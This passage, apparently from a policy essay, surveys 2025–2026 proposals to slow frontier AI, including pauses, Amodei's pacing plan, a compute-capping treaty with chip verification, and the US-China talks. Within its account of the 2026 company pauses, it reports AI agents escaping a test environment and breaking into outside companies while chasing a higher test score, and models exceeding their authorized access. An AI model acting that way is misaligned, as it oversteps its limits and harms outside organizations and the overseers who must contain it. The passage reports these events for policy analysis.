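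This ban has no fixed length, so a company could not wait for it to end. It is also narrower than the 2023 pause, because companies could keep training stronger models for medicine or translation. But it is hard to know when they have gone too far. Developers train a model, measure it and then train a better one, which might turn out to be much more capable than they expected. The Australian scientists who made mousepox deadlier did not expect that result either.

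A draft treaty from two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has a similar condition in its preamble. Countries would declare that human-level AI should come only once the international community was confident of controlling it. The draft's main tool is a worldwide cap on computing power. A cap is much easier to apply than such a condition, since developers know roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts.

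### Pacing

The employees' statement of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026) but did not forbid anything. The frontier means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, put the number of signers at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the effort but wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". People could sign without agreeing that the time had come, which helps explain why so many did.

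By September, Amodei thought that it had. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, which is called recursive self-improvement. Joy had feared much the same of robots. Amodei's other reason was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without being asked to. He worried that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

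He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
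3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer a slower race. Rivals have little reason to trust a company's promise to slow down if they cannot see whether it is kept, so evaluators matter most at the start of a slowdown. Banks already accept similar monitoring from government supervisors, who sometimes work alongside bank staff.

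In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei distinguished pacing from halting, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and outlined a law for frontier companies (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to testing, and admit embedded evaluators. He also proposed that the government be able to block both commercial releases and internal training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions (quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

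This agency would closely resemble the one Fukuyama proposed, but it would oversee a technology he thought needed very little regulation. It would also step in earlier than his, because an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

The other two parts of the outline concern speed. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models, except for safety work. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He would also let the agency block any model that passed a certain level of capability without comparable improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he preferred such thresholds to caps on computing power but proposed no figures for the thresholds.

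A waiting period limits how many times a year AI can help build its own successor. A 90-day wait would allow about four times a year, a 60-day wait about six, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has set itself about 26. None of these waits limits the size of each improvement. The rule would also apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by taking many small steps. An agency could add the steps together, but it would need better measurements than METR's, which became unreliable this year.

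### A treaty that would restrict research

Better methods gradually weaken a fixed limit on computing power, so people who want the limit to last have a reason to restrict research on methods too.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They admitted that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

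Of all the AI proposals, this comes closest to relinquishment, because it would limit what people may try to find out. It is more precise than Joy's essay, but its definition would still be hard to apply. A method that halves the cost of training a translation program may also halve the cost of training something dangerous. A method for training one model on many scattered computers would help both universities without large data centres and anyone hiding from inspectors. The American biology policy had a similar problem when a broad definition stopped ordinary studies of tuberculosis.

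Enforcement would also be more intrusive. A researcher can test an idea on a few computers and describe it on one page, so inspectors would have to watch people as well as machines. They might interview staff, read unpublished papers and protect employees who, as Joy wanted scientists to do, reported their colleagues. Dyson's objection about censorship applies strongly to these measures.

The proposals would treat the same activities differently:

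| Activity | Pause (2023) | Ban with conditions (2025) | Pacing (Amodei, 2026) | MIRI treaty draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling today's chatbots | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training a somewhat stronger model | Forbidden for at least six months | Allowed | Allowed if safety keeps up | Forbidden above the computing limit |
| Building superintelligence | Forbidden during the pause | Forbidden until both conditions hold | Slowed, with humans kept involved | Forbidden until the risks are under control |
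| Finding a more efficient way to train | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly allowed | Forbidden if it leads towards superintelligence |

### Counting chips

Treaty writers favor limits on computing power because it depends on physical objects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Supply is much more concentrated than in DNA synthesis, which has 700 or more providers.

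Scher and colleagues would verify their limit by tracking the chips and checking what people do with them. In outline, such a system might work like this:

1. Manufacturers record every advanced chip they make and every buyer.
2. Owners declare the chips they already have, and inspectors compare the declarations with sales records.
3. Owners keep large numbers of chips only in registered data centres, where inspectors can count them.
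4. Intelligence agencies look for secret data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling.
5. Operators keep records of what the chips compute, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to see whether the records are true.
6. Inspectors add up the computing used at different sites, so that a developer cannot divide one large training run into several small ones.

The fifth step is the hardest. The same chips can train a new model or answer questions from an old one's customers, so finding the chips does not show how they are being used. Companies would also worry that inspectors might copy their methods, much as drug firms worried about inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

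The size of the task depends on the limit. Suppose a treaty allowed 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that a good chip from 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer who wanted to reach the limit in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need:

chips = 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8,640,000) ≈ 2,900

Those chips would use about 4 megawatts of electricity. The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts and cannot be kept secret, but a 4-megawatt building would be much easier to overlook. A lower limit would be safer in one way but harder to police.

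### What wears the limit away

Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Estimates of the reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, because researchers measure different things. The low estimates are generally based on the computing needed to predict text with the same accuracy. The highest are based on the computing needed to match an earlier leading model's test scores, so they also include gains from better training data and from copying stronger models.

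If the number of chips needed fell to a third each year, a developer could match the 2,900-chip model after two years with about 320 chips. If it fell to a sixtieth each year, a single chip would be enough. The faster rate seems unlikely to last two years, but even the slower one would soon weaken a fixed limit. To hold AI capabilities steady at that slower rate, the treaty's members would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

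Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. A limit on training alone would miss this.

Open-weight models would also make a halt harder to enforce. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and some companies publish them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. Nobody can recall the copies, and running a model takes far less computing than training one, so a treaty could stop new releases but not the use of models people already have.

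Open-weight models trail the leaders by only four months, which also limits what one company or country can gain by stopping alone. If the leaders paused for six months and everyone else kept their pace, open-weight models would overtake them. But a pause would probably slow some open-weight developers too, because they train their models on the leaders' answers, a practice called distillation. Amodei wants to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Willison noted that Anthropic was absent from a rival letter defending open-weight models, though the company replied that it had never advocated banning them.

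China might eventually make its own advanced chips, which would weaken the choke point. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips they were still allowed to buy while they tried to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, there is still time to negotiate, but export controls give China another reason to build factories that foreign inspectors might never enter.

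### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents left a closed testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

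On September 20 another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on October 1 after OpenAI tightened its security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

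The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that the company would wait longer if the work was not ready. Diario TI reported that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

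These pauses were real sacrifices in a market where a few weeks can matter, but they were short. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time, and 11 days is less than a tenth. Each company also decided for itself when to resume. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) noted that Anthropic, like its competitors, had kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei's September essay.

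The embedded evaluators have started work too. Punto Informatico reported that six METR researchers had had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but complained that the companies were not giving the full access they had promised, because they wanted to protect their trade secrets. Joy had foreseen that problem in his plan for inspections.

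### The White House accord and the state laws

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for advanced AI. Mascellino (2026) described its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president presented the accord as an alternative to regulating the companies, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

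The accord had no timetable for some of its promises until December 3, when officials met the six signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and each company hires its own auditor.

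Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure, which may discourage recklessness, but they do not cap training or stop research.

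Disclosure also depends on companies reporting honestly. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California and keeping another that it treats as the real one. He thought a less scrupulous company could meet a reporting requirement without becoming much safer. The same could happen with the risk assessments Amodei wants, unless someone independent can reject a bad one.

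Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. The chances of Congress passing such a law may improve in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction.

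### Washington and Beijing

No international agreement limits AI research. In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

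When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement.

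That promise is worth having, but it resembles the earlier cases in which restraint meant giving up little, because few generals want a machine to be able to start a war without them. Each country would also find it extremely difficult to check how the other makes its military decisions, and both remain free under the promise to train any AI system they like.

On November 16, three days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test relations between the two countries. The restrictions may protect the American lead that Amodei thinks would allow the United States to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China that a joint limit would be fair. China's Global Times,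 quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

### The case against slowing down

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to Alberto, he also rejected Amodei's proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". A serious argument for his position is that if America stopped and China did not, the dangerous systems would still arrive, under the control of a government that Americans cannot vote out. The Extropy Institute had made much the same argument against Joy's plan.

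How far a delay would set a country back depends on the size of its lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He thinks tighter chip controls and better security against theft could protect the rest. This argument supports a modest delay, but not a long pause by one country alone.

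Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and other companies could do the same. This is a fair point, since each of the pauses in 2026 was one company's decision, but it becomes weaker as companies compete more closely. Freedom Bunker, a news aggregator hostile to Amodei's plan, pointed out that Google had introduced four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Amodei wrote that if even one company defected, that would be enough to endanger the public.

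Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse published models, but it would not have prevented the July break-ins, because the agents responsible were running in an internal OpenAI test.

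Slowing AI research could also delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a delay of one or two years, but he still thinks the delay would be worth it to lower the risk of a disaster. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or doubts that the extra time would reduce it, could reasonably disagree.

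Other critics worry more about who would control a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy without addressing how to make regulators trustworthy. He also expected the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out newcomers. Amodei would exempt small companies, but the exemption would protect a company only until it tried to build a frontier model, when it would need the lawyers, auditors and security staff that its established rivals already have. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his first proposal, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

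A treaty might concentrate power further, since the American and Chinese governments would decide who could use large numbers of chips. Open-weight models spread that power more widely, including to people who would misuse it. Amodei's defined procedure for blocking a model would give companies some protection against arbitrary decisions by officials. Courts and legislators could add more protection, but appeals would take time, and a company allowed to keep training during its appeal could finish the model before the judges ruled.
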